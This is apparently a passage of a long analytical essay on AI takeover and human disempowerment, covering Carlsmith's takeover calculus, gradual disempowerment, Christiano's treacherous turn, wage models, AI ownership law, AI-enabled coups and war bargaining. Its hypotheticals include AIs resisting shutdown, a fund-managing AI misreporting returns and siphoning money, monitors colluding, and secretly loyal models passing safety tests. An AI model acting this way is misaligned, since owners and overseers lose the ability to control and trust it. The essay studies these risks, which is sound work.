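Power might be useful to an AI without being worth the trouble of seizing. In a later essay, Carlsmith compares an AI's best "rogue" option with its best non-rogue one. His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to lie, steal and then live abroad under a false name. Whether she tries it depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she minds lying and stealing, how much she wants to avoid being caught, and how happy she is in her job.

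Carlsmith's framework can be put as a simple formula. Let *A* be the value the AI places on having taken over, *I* how much it minds what it must do to get there, *F* the value it places on trying and failing, and *S* the value of its best lawful option. If *p* is the chance of success, the AI makes the attempt when

p × (A − I) + (1 − p) × F > S

The table shows the chance of success it would need if *A* is 100.

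| Value of the lawful option (S) | Dislike of the means (I) | Value of failure (F) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 | above 60 per cent |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | above 90 per cent |
| 60 | 20 | 0 | above 75 per cent |
| 60 | 0 | −100 | above 80 per cent |
| 90 | 20 | 0 | no chance is high enough |

Barnett's proposal to let AIs own property would raise *S*. Good policing would lower *p*, and harsh penalties would lower *F*. Yudkowsky and Bostrom assume that *p* would eventually be close to 1, so *F* would hardly matter. If the AI could also take over in many ways, it could probably find one it did not mind, so *I* would be close to zero. It would then attempt a takeover even if it valued the result only slightly more than its lawful option.

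An AI with limited goals would find a takeover less attractive. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make at least one paperclip, and which takes over the world to keep checking that it has succeeded. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that this plan loses its appeal if it carries even a 1 per cent chance that someone will shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip. An AI with a short deadline, like Bales's stock-trading system, would have no time for a takeover.

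Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build AIs that care about the unlimited future. But people will want AIs that can manage their retirement savings or help a company grow over five years, and training could produce longer-term goals by accident. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* notes that developers will also train AIs to care about the law and about not harming people, concerns that have no end date. An AI that wanted to prevent harm might want to prevent it centuries from now, and might think it could do so better if it were in charge.

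AIs might also object to the means. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An AI willing to permanently disempower humanity to gain power would have to give such things hardly any weight. Thorstad grants that training often goes wrong. One simple AI, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. But he thinks systems that understand human morality are much less likely to make such mistakes. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused on moral grounds.

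The refusal is good evidence that GPT-4o understands the objection, but much weaker evidence that a more capable AI would act on it, since an AI waiting for its chance would also refuse.

An aversion would also have to cover every way of taking over. An AI trained never to kill might not object to designing another AI that would. But if an AI could take over only by lying to people or hacking data centres, even fairly crude training against lying and hacking might be enough. How reliable an AI's aversions must be therefore depends partly on how many ways it has to take over.

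Success may also be far from certain. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible", but not obvious, that the first superintelligent AI could take over on its own if AI abilities grew extremely fast. Its developers would already have slightly weaker AIs, which they could use to improve security and watch the new AI for signs of trouble. That would lower *p*, though an AI might still try despite poor odds if it expected a rival to overtake it.

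The AIs keeping watch could be dangerous too. They might help the AI they were guarding, or each might stop taking orders for its own reasons. People could then lose control even if no single AI was strong enough to take it from them. Carlsmith thinks people may well be able to avoid a single all-powerful AI, but he expects it to be much harder to avoid relying on powerful AIs not to turn against them when they could.

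## The case that a lawful transition could still ruin people

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose their influence, and perhaps their lives, without a treacherous turn, which requires an AI that wants power and hides it. In gradual disempowerment, nobody needs to break the law. People lose influence one decision at a time, as employers, governments and even friends find that an AI does the job better or more cheaply.

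### Why institutions serve people

People steer economies, states and cultures deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people. A factory needs workers, a treasury needs taxpayers with incomes, and an army needs soldiers who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence does more to make institutions serve people than deliberate steering does, and that we underrate it because we have never seen a society without it. Even the cruellest governments have needed people to staff their police, and those that could not meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

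Rentier states, whose governments live mainly on oil or similar income, are the closest thing to a test of this argument. Such a government needs little from taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, which makes it less answerable to everyone else. This supports the argument, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which shows that institutions can outlast the need that helped create them. Every rentier state also still relies on human soldiers and officials, so none shows what would happen if a government needed nobody.

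### Work and income

In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the total. So most of the economy is people making things for other people. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and she has the money because somebody pays her to work. If AIs did all this work, most people would lose their main income and, with it, most of their say over what the economy produces.

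Companies would have good reasons to replace human workers with AIs. They can copy a trained AI for little more than the cost of the hardware it runs on, while a new specialist takes years to train. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, but few such rules apply to AIs. A company that insists on human approval for every investment will act more slowly than competitors that don't. People who expect AIs to take over a profession will stop training for it, so employers will need AIs even sooner.

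Workers might get little warning from their wages. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks to zero within a fixed time. Wages rise at first, then collapse before AIs can do everything, so workers would be doing better than ever shortly before they lost their incomes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on dividends or state benefits while most economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. This could happen if AIs bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials, or if companies stopped maintaining supply chains for customers with little to spend.

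### Outbid for farmland

Suppose a hectare of farmland feeds five people and rents for $500 a year, so each person's food includes $100 of rent. The same hectare covered in solar panels would produce 1,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year. AI-run companies buy more and more electricity for their data centres, until its price is $100 per megawatt-hour above the cost of the panels and their upkeep. A solar company can then offer the landowner up to $100,000 a year. A farmer would have to match that offer to keep the land, raising the rent in each person's food from $100 to $20,000. If growing and delivering that food also takes 4 megawatt-hours of energy, the higher energy price adds another $400.

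Nobody in this example steals, lies or breaks a contract. But someone with no job, land or shares cannot pay about $20,000 more a year for food, and will starve unless somebody else pays.

Barnett answers that most people would have other income. He expects them to live on interest, dividends and the sale of assets, much like Hanson's retirees, who live on their savings under laws that protect them. He also lists welfare, charity, help from relatives, and jobs for which customers prefer a human. He agrees that it would be bad if AIs left a large part of humanity destitute, but thinks automation will create so much wealth that providing for everyone will be easy.

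The example partly supports him. A woman who owns a fifth of a hectare receives $20,000 a year in rent, the same amount as the rent included in the price of her food, so higher rents do not make her poorer. Technology could help too. A human body runs on 100 watts, or about 0.9 megawatt-hours a year. If factories could turn electricity into food with 10 per cent efficiency, feeding one person would take about 9 megawatt-hours a year, and the higher electricity price would add about $900 to that person's yearly food bill instead of $20,300. AIs would also presumably cover deserts with solar panels before they bid for good farmland, so food would become this expensive only after the AI economy had grown enormously.

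Still, property protects only people who have it, and even $900 is too much for someone with no income. A government could solve this by taxing away the rent on land and sharing it equally. With one hectare for every five people, everyone would receive $20,000, which is the cost of the land needed to grow their food. So in this example, whether people starve depends more on whether the government still has reasons to look after people who contribute nothing to it than on whether AIs respect property.

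Erich Grunewald, commenting on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, compared people to the Neanderthals. Our ancestors contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction without a single decisive attack, even though fighting harmed our ancestors too and they also fought one another. People might similarly lose a long competition for land and energy with a larger and faster-growing population of AIs. Barnett agreed that a less intelligent population sometimes dies out this way, but denied that this normally happens when two populations have different values. He also thinks the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent is weak.

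### The state's need for citizens

Governments funded by taxes on human work have to care about schools, health and public order. If AI companies provided most of the revenue, educating people would no longer pay for itself, and governments would lose less revenue by neglecting them. Soldiers and police officers also restrain governments, because they can refuse to fire on a crowd and may turn against leaders who mistreat the population they come from. A government with AI weapons could act without their cooperation, and with AI surveillance it might stop protests before they started.

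AIs may also come to draft laws and help judges interpret them. Even if nobody intended it, the law could become too complicated for citizens to use without an AI's help.

In the relative version, this could look like good government. Crime and petty corruption fall, elections continue, and politicians choose between options AIs have drafted. In the absolute version, the state puts its own survival first, treats human judgement as a delay or a security risk, and gradually removes people from its decisions.

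### Culture without human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, customs and beliefs as competing to spread. Until now, these have needed people to spread, so an ideology that badly damaged the communities that adopted it tended to disappear when those communities lost out to others. If AIs could also create beliefs and pass them on, an ideology could thrive while ruining every person who held it.

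Kulveit and colleagues' early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. A user can now get an unrelated company's model to behave like Sydney with a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues concede that Sydney did little harm. It also spread largely because people found it interesting, so it is weak evidence that a culture could do without people.

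"Gradual Disempowerment" compares relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Indigenous artists have better tools and can reach more people than ever, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. In its account of absolute disempowerment, AIs use people as a resource in ideological struggles that people barely understand.

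### How each loss speeds the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the relationships through which governments could restrain companies, and voters could restrain governments, can also work against people. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to influence policy and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising, win looser rules, and replace more workers.

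Attempts to protect people in one area can weaken them in another. If the state supports everyone from taxes on AI companies, as in the land tax example, people depend on a government that no longer depends on them for revenue. If the state controls AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, it also gains power over what they hear about the government. Giving voters more direct power would make it easier to influence the state by manipulating public opinion.

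Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and restricting what AIs may own. But each would give up some of the wealth AI could create, and the more a rule gave up, the more companies would gain by evading it. A country that adopted strict rules on its own might also fall behind the others. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

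### Christiano's sudden ending

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had told a similar story in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning makes it easier to reach goals that we can measure quickly. A campaign can test which messages win a person's vote, but it cannot use the same trial and error to find out whether her vote will help create the society she wants. In his story, as AIs get better at hitting measurable targets, the targets diverge from what people care about. Police forces reduce the number of complaints by suppressing them. Investors in very profitable companies try to use the profits to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded.

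For a while, people can correct such failures by choosing better targets. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them, and they have to leave the corrections to AIs that also pursue measurable targets. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, partly because they do get richer for a time.

Christiano also thinks training could produce AIs that seek influence for its own sake. They would score well in training, because doing good work is a way to gain influence. Once released, they would cooperate only while that served them best and then stop, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. Giving more responsibility to AIs that seemed honest would reward them for appearing that way, whether or not they were.

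His story can end suddenly once society relies on so many automated systems that it could not recover if many failed together. The influence-seeking AIs then have more to gain from positioning themselves for the aftermath than from cooperating. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster causes a few systems to fail, their failures disrupt others, and people are left with powerful AIs they cannot remove. The transition could be lawful for years and still end in a catastrophe that nobody had planned.

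People could also lose control without bloodshed. A general might give an order that the automated army ignores. The government would try to regain control, but the systems it used to do so might not obey either. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared handing work to AIs with hiring 100 billion employees. Once they do nearly everything, people have nobody else to rely on, and the employees could stop any attempt to undo the change.

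Christiano says all this could happen if developers fail to make AIs that try to do what people want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could be disempowered even if developers succeeded. If they are right, making AIs faithful to their owners would remove the influence-seekers from Christiano's story, but companies would still have the same reasons to replace workers.

### Would people see it coming and resist?

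AIs that served people faithfully could also warn them. An honest adviser could tell a voter that a bill would reduce her influence, or show a minister where present trends lead. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend better forecasting tools and AI delegates that represent people's interests. With such advisers, people would be much less likely to drift into ruin without noticing.

Even people who understand the danger may be unable to prevent it on their own. Suppose 1,000 companies of equal size compete, and an honest AI tells every owner that people will lose control of the economy if all of them hand their decisions to AIs. An owner who refuses to hand over hers may lose her business while changing at most a thousandth of the outcome. She needs a binding agreement with the other owners more than she needs better information. Honest AIs could help negotiate and monitor one, though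 some of them would be working for owners who hoped to avoid joining.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks people would resist much more than these stories suggest. His *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, along with Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes AI harms accumulating until society collapses. Jedlička accepts that they were right to bring society into the discussion of AI risk, but objects that they include only feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out feedback that would slow or reverse it. Society in their accounts slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition.

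He names several processes that could change the course of events. People act on how they interpret a technology, whatever its actual effects, much as a false rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. Those who lose jobs or autonomy may organise against AI, while those whose living depends on it may organise to defend it. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so the European Union may cope with lost jobs better than the United States. Personal feelings about AI could also divide people, since some will bond with AI companions and others will rebel against machines that tell them how to live.

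Jedlička calls one possible result a "social singularity", in which people expect a technological singularity (an abrupt change in the world once AI passes some threshold) and react strongly enough to redirect how AI is developed, used or governed. This could happen before AI reaches the threshold, or could even prevent AI from ever reaching it, so predicting disempowerment might help to prevent it.

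He says that some paths may end in gradual disempowerment, that others may end in backlash or open conflict, and that the process might continue gradually for years before a revolution interrupts it. He concludes that a smooth transition to disempowerment is less likely than proponents of the idea suggest. He supports this mostly with historical analogies, which he offers as a guide to recurring patterns and not as a forecast.

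Jedlička's criticism is partly right. Kulveit and colleagues say little about political movements, and billions of people probably wouldn't lose their livelihoods quietly. But they do consider a counteracting force, governments restraining markets, and argue that it could backfire. They also expect AI-equipped police to make revolt much harder, which Jedlička mentions but does not refute.

Jedlička's own examples suggest that timing matters. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, but he acknowledges that such revolts often had little lasting effect. He also cites strikes in the creative industries, where workers have demanded rules on the use of AI. A strike puts pressure on an employer only while the employer needs the strikers. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, but the harm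 is still small then, so fewer people have a reason to join. People might still act in time if Jedlička is right that fear of future harm can mobilise them.

### Is a peaceful transfer wrong?

Suppose the transfer goes as Barnett hopes, and people keep their rights and a comfortable income while AIs come to own nearly everything. In the comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Barnett asks readers to imagine robots that are made of silicon and look different from people, but are identical to them in every relevant way, including how they behave and feel happiness and pain. Over time, the robots lawfully acquire most of the world's wealth.

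Barnett sees no reason to worry about this. The robots have essentially the same moral worth as people and the same right to make their own choices, and we normally let people become rich by lawful means. He concludes that anyone who fears a peaceful takeover by other AIs should be able to name a morally relevant difference between those AIs and his robots. He does not count being made of silicon as one, and he suspects that much of the worry is discrimination against non-biological minds.

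Barnett rejects the argument that robots would never kill us because they are like us, since people have committed genocide against other people over arbitrary differences. He also rejects the argument that the robots would share our values, since human groups often disagree deeply and most people's selfish wishes hardly overlap. He adds that we approve of humanity's rise because we identify with humanity. We could instead identify with all intelligent beings, and then we could take the AIs' side too.

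This is a good argument against objecting to AI wealth merely because the owners are machines. But the example assumes that the robots have feelings, which may be the main thing in doubt with real AIs. Barnett accepts that a peaceful transfer could leave the future nearly worthless if the AIs that inherited it felt nothing. He doesn't expect that outcome, and imagines artificial minds with mental lives at least as rich as ours.

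Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, agreed with Barnett about the robots' rights and thought that a future run largely by AIs could well be desirable. He was concerned with the responsibility of the people who make them. He imagined a nursery full of babies who, according to an oracle, will one day have enormous influence. People should take more care than usual over raising them, he argued, even though each child will have the ordinary rights of an adult. He thought people could likewise respect the rights of any AIs that exist and still be choosy about which ones to create. Barnett largely agreed, and said that he too wanted people to try to shape the future for the better.

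Cotton-Barratt also worried that after a peaceful takeover, the AIs might decide that people use too many resources, reduce people's rights by legitimate means, and then cull them until a small population lives in something like a nature reserve. Barnett's definition of peaceful disempowerment excludes the loss of people's rights, but a transfer could meet that definition for decades and then stop meeting it after a single vote.

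This worry is more serious because AIs are easy to copy, a difference that Barnett's example does not address. Suppose there are a million AIs with one vote each, and their number doubles every year while the human population stays at 8 billion. They would outnumber people after 13 years. If they voted together, a constitution that required a two-thirds majority to change people's rights would delay them by only one more year. A legislature could let AIs own property without giving them votes, but they could still spend their wealth lobbying it to reverse that decision.

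## The case that people, not AIs, would hold the wealth and power

Several economists who have modelled an economy run by AIs expect the gains to go to people, though perhaps to very few of them. People start out owning all the wealth, including the AIs. If anyone with the right hardware can run another copy of an AI, the AI's work will sell for little more than the cost of running it, and the profits will go to whoever owns the hardware. People could then keep nearly all the wealth even if almost nobody's work was worth much.

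### How far wages would fall

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the technology for doing every useful kind of work with computing power. Each piece of work can then use either a person's time or a certain amount of computing. As computing becomes abundant, machines take on all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and advancing science. People may keep some of the rest, such as crafts and hospitality.

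From then on, a worker is worth the computing she saves. If a machine could do an hour of her work with $5 of computing, no employer will pay her more than $5. Restrepo writes this as

wage = A × CEU

where CEU, or compute-equivalent units, is the computing it would take to replace her in the most demanding work she can do, and A is what one more unit of computing adds to output. Work that firms leave to people pays even less than this, since otherwise they would automate it.

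Both A and CEU settle at fixed values, so wages stop growing while the economy keeps growing with the supply of computing. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and all of today's computers together at about 10²¹. With 8 billion people, those figures imply that once computing capacity had doubled 20 to 30 times, workers would receive at most 1 per cent of income and nearly all the rest would go to the owners of computers.

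*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) looks more closely at wages during that transition. The model divides work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing each would take. Machines can do every task below a certain threshold, which rises over time. The economy needs all the tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another.

The table shows a simple version of their model. There is one unit of labour, and in any task that machines can do, a unit of capital does as much as a unit of labour. (The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.)

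| Share of tasks machines can do | Units of capital | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 per cent | 9 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 70 per cent | 9 | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 80 per cent | 9 | 9 | 3.2 |
| 90 per cent | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 90 per cent | 99 | 55 | 30 |
| all | 99 | 100 | 1 |

Wages rise at first because machines make the economy more productive and it still needs people for the remaining tasks. By the time machines can do 90 per cent of tasks, there are so many workers for the rest that an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. More capital would make labour scarce again, and with 99 units of capital the wage would rise to 30. But once machines can do every task, adding capital no longer raises the wage, which is 1 even though output reaches 100.

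Korinek and Suh show that wages could rise forever if enough tasks were always too complex for machines. Societies could also reserve some jobs for people, such as priest or judge, and enough of these jobs might keep wages growing. But in Korinek and Suh's simulations of full automation within 5 or 20 years, the economy grows about ten times as fast as it would on past trends, and wages collapse.

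Restrepo proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, because otherwise some of them could produce things the old way. In the table, the last wage likewise equals the first. But the first row describes an economy with no working machines, and people used to a wage of 4.3 would lose more than three-quarters of it. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if the old way of producing needs scarce resources that the AI economy also uses, as in the farmland example above.

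### What an AI worker would earn

By the same reasoning, AI workers would end up even worse off than human ones. Suppose the law let AIs own themselves, and an AI accountant charged $50 an hour while renting its hardware for $5. Anyone could rent the same hardware, run another copy and make $45 an hour, so people would keep adding copies until the fee fell to about $5. A human accountant would then earn about $5 an hour too, but she could spend it on food, while the AI would have to pay its whole fee to the data centre. The AI could save only if it already owned its hardware, and then its savings would come from owning capital, as any other owner's could.

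A reader asked Barnett how AIs that nobody owned would get money. People could give it to them, but probably wouldn't give much. A government could pay AIs a basic income, but then anyone could bankrupt it by making more AIs, so the government would have to decide which AIs people were allowed to create. That left wages, which the reader expected to fall to the cost of running the AI unless laws or strong social norms kept them up.

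The reader also questioned Barnett's comparison of people in an AI economy to the landed aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution, many of whom stayed rich while their class lost its dominance. Other people overtook the aristocrats by earning wages, which AIs would not earn. People would eventually lose their wages too, but they would still have the wealth they started with.

Barnett replied that freed slaves mostly received no property either, and still gained some independence by working for pay. He sees nothing inherently wrong with AIs earning only enough to keep running. He also thinks they could earn more than that at first, because labour is scarce today compared with capital. He suggested that if GPT-4o could sell its own work, it might make $20 a month, enough to cover its hosting and perhaps leave some over. And if regulation made new AIs expensive to create, AI wages could stay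 high indefinitely.

The first AIs to own themselves would plausibly earn more than their running costs. But if this lasted only a few years, they would gain only a small stake, with no reason for it to grow faster than people's wealth unless AIs spent less or invested better. Regulation that limited the supply of AIs would also be a doubtful source of wealth for them, because the people who imposed the limit could decide who profited from it. They could, for example, sell licences to create AIs and keep the money.

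Barnett was also asked where such AIs would come from, since companies want AIs that serve them. He thinks developers may fail to give an AI exactly the goals they intended, or may make an independent one on purpose, much as parents want children with lives of their own. An AI could also outlast the person it was built to serve.

### What the law lets an AI own

In late 2026 an AI system is still legally property. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* explains that the company that owns an AI sells its work, signs the contracts and keeps the income, and that if the AI refuses to work, the company can switch it off and train a more obedient one. An AI can negotiate a contract, and American law will generally hold the person or firm using it to the terms, but the AI is not a party to the contract and cannot sue if the other side breaks it.

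Some American legislatures have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also deny personhood to animals and natural features such as rivers. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from owning property or serving as a company's director or manager.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in the 2010s that American company law might already offer a way round such bans. A person sets up a limited liability company and writes an operating agreement that commits it to follow a program's decisions. She puts money into the company, then resigns as its only member. If the company survives without her, the program makes all its decisions. The program would not need to be a legal person, because the company is one and can own a house, hire staff and go to court.

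This might not work. Many states normally require a company to dissolve after it has had no members for some time, and a judge might refuse to enforce an agreement written to avoid this. Legislatures could also close the loophole once people began to use it. But an AI may not need a lasting company without members. A human owner who signs whatever her AI puts in front of her gives it much the same powers, and a ban on AI personhood would not prevent her from doing so.

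### Control without title

Barnett gives the example of an AI that serves a billionaire until he dies. The AI might keep doing what it thinks he would have wanted, and resist anyone who tried to shut it down or give it new instructions. His heirs would own his companies, but the AI would know the business, hold the passwords and give the orders.

Living owners could lose control too, and they might not notice. Suppose an AI manages $1 billion for a family and earns 15 per cent a year. It reports 12 per cent and uses overpriced contracts to move the rest to other companies it runs. After 26 years, these companies hold about as much as the family. The family's fortune has grown to $19 billion, so it has no obvious reason to complain.

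This would be embezzlement if anyone could prove it. But the family's AI, like the AI fund manager in the first test case, could also gain control without committing a crime, as long as the family could not tell which of its decisions to overrule.

One of the *Gradual Disempowerment* writers raises a related problem in a comment on *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel. Today, someone who knows nothing about business can keep up with the market by buying a small piece of every large company. If new kinds of capital appeared quickly, no fund could track them all, and AIs would be the first to know which ones would pay. The commenter expects people's share of capital to fall to roughly zero. Trammell and Patel expect owners to hire AI investors themselves and get the best advice they can afford. Both sides could agree that AIs would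 have the best information and still disagree about whether the AIs would use it for their clients.

An AI might be able to get legal title to people's property as well. *On Owning Galaxies*, an online essay that criticizes the idea that today's shareholders will one day own galaxies, argues that an AI far smarter than people could find a legally binding way to get them to sign their property over. Courts can cancel a contract if one side was deceived or improperly pressured, but a judge would first have to detect the manipulation.

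Owners have some defences. The family in the example could hire a second AI, from a different developer, to check the first one's accounts. It could also ask why its manager was earning only 12 per cent if others were earning 15. These checks work if the AIs don't collude and at least one of them is honest. They would fail if every AI on offer had the same hidden goals, or if all the managers took a similar cut.

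### How capital owners could pull ahead

Suppose that AIs do serve their owners faithfully. Most people own very little, so the question becomes which people end up with the wealth.

The economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth becomes more concentrated with each generation because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Capital used to need workers, so as the rich accumulated more of it, each extra machine earned less and each worker earned more. For example, a worker who already has two hammers gains little from a third. As a result, capital owners in rich countries have never received much more than 40 per cent of national income. But robots that can do all the work don't need workers, so owners could keep adding robots without driving down their own returns in this way. Their share of income would approach 100 per cent.

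In 2023 the richest 1 per cent of American households owned 54 per cent of publicly traded shares held by households, and the poorer half owned 1 per cent. If all income were divided as those shares are, the average household in the poorer half would receive a fiftieth of the overall average. The economy would have to grow fiftyfold for that household to receive what the average household gets now. The poorer half also own other assets, but about half of their wealth is real estate, mostly their homes. Trammell and Patel doubt that a cheap house would gain much value in an economy of robots and data centres.

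The gap could keep widening after that. Small differences in saving would add up among people, as they could between people and AIs. Once nobody has wages, a family that spends its fortune can never earn it back. The rich can also buy into young private companies, which are closed to most small investors. Such companies held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold about 19 per cent today. Poor countries would lose their usual way of catching up, which is to make better use of their workers by bringing in foreign machines and methods.

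Trammell and Patel recommend a high, progressive tax on capital. It would have to be close to worldwide, because capital can leave a country that taxes it. Suppose an investor has the same amount of capital in two countries, and when one raises its tax, she puts all her new investment in the other. She would have twice as much in the low-tax country after about a decade if capital earns 5 per cent a year, but in less than a year if it earns 100 per cent. A single tax haven that attracted enough robots might soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

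They think democracies would otherwise find redistribution easier than they do now, since governments would no longer need to reward people for working hard. But this would require voters to keep their power after the economy no longer depended on them. Trammell and Patel suggest that people might keep a say because they could do serious damage, much as a worker today could threaten to release a virus. The commenter from *Gradual Disempowerment* answered that a virus endangers people far more than it endangers a state that runs on machines, and that a government facing such threats would have a reason to want fewer people around. That seems right, so the power to do damage is a poor basis for democracy.

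*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how the owners of AI companies could come to control the state, which Carvalho considers possible but unlikely. In this scenario, governments desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals give AI companies lighter rules. This helps the companies buy up much of the rest of the economy, such as energy and logistics, and they become partners of the security services. They can then punish a country by cutting off the AI that its businesses run on. The elite no longer needs the rest of the population, so it has no incentive to support a basic income. Carvalho's main remedy is competition policy, which would have to come while governments are still stronger than the companies.

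Even rich shareholders might not be safe. *On Owning Galaxies* describes a hypothetical chief executive whose AI is far smarter than people and obeys only him. He would be unlikely to step down just because the board told him it had the legal right to dismiss him. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied in the comments that such an AI would be very hard to get. He argued that companies train their models to follow a written specification, and that an executive who wanted to replace it with his own wishes would need skilled staff to help him for months without anyone telling the government. Another commenter thought a whole company might more easily use its AI to benefit itself at everyone else's expense.

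### Seizing power with obedient AIs

The executive in this example would be staging an AI-enabled coup. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson and co-authors, argues that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies could become able to stage one, even in established democracies.

At present, anyone who wants to seize power needs help from many people. Suppose a plot depends on 50 officers, and each has a 95 per cent chance of going along with it and keeping quiet. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them do is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent. If 50 copies of one AI model took the officers' place, they would probably all respond to the order in the same way. So if the model had a 95 per cent chance of obeying, the plot would have close to a 95 per cent chance of getting past this stage.

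If developers had instead reliably trained the model to refuse unlawful orders, every copy would refuse, and an AI army could be harder to misuse than a human one. So it matters a great deal whose orders the AIs put first. Forethought imagines a country that rushes to buy robot soldiers because a rival is arming. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody makes clear which comes first when the two conflict. Given an illegal order, the robots would then sometimes put the head of state ahead of the law.

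An AI workforce would also make it easier for a ruler to stay in power. If he no longer depended on human workers, he could ignore a general strike, and could later replace even the people who had helped him.

Forethought calls this risk "singular loyalties", because AIs in government or the army would openly answer to one leader. It also warns that a chief executive who had replaced his researchers with obedient AIs could tell them to make the next models secretly loyal to him. Those models would help design their successors and pass the loyalty on, until it reached the systems that ran the army. Each new model might pass its safety tests, because it would behave well until the coup began. In small demonstrations, researchers have already built models that hide a goal until they can act on it.

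The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable AIs. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company might be able to run millions or even billions of copies of a system as good as a human expert. A few executives or officials could reserve the newest version for themselves, perhaps citing security, and use it to design weapons or hack the army's existing robots. They would not need to control most of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the other forces from intervening.

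The report recommends that developers train AIs to refuse to help with coups, let outside experts check them for hidden loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent groups. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier, so that no single person directs enough of it to take over. This would restore part of the old protection, since a plotter would need help from several systems that might respond differently.

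A plotter could also be wrong about whom his AIs obey. According to the report, he might stage a coup with AIs that are only pretending to be loyal, and they might later seize power for themselves. By then he could already have replaced the soldiers and officials who might have resisted them.

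## When trade pays an AI better than force

In Carlsmith's comparison, an AI weighs an attempted takeover against its best lawful option. People who feared an attack could improve that option by offering the AI more. War destroys part of what the sides are fighting over, so a peaceful division can leave both better off. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions there is a settlement that two rational states would both prefer to fighting. This raises the question of why such states ever go to war, and the same question arises for people and AIs.

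### The bargain both sides prefer

Suppose an AI and humanity are dividing everything of value, which adds up to 1. If they fought, the AI would win it all with probability 0.8, and each side would lose 0.1 in the fighting. The AI therefore expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from war, and humanity expects 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. These are their disagreement points, what each side expects to get if bargaining fails. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.7 and 0.9 is better for both sides than fighting.

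Some things are hard to divide, such as an AI's off-switch, which either works or doesn't. The political scientist Robert Powell points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the two sides could draw lots for such a prize, with the same odds that war would give them, and avoid the destruction of fighting. However, the loser might not honour the result.

Bargaining can also fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. If people think the AI has an even chance of winning, they expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from war and will concede at most 0.6. The AI, which thinks its chance is 0.8, will not accept less than 0.7, so no deal satisfies both. They could compare evidence, but each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength, since seeming stronger gets it better terms.

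### Promises that a stronger AI could break

A commitment problem can cause a war even when both sides agree on their odds of winning. Both would prefer some deal to war, but the deal fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it.

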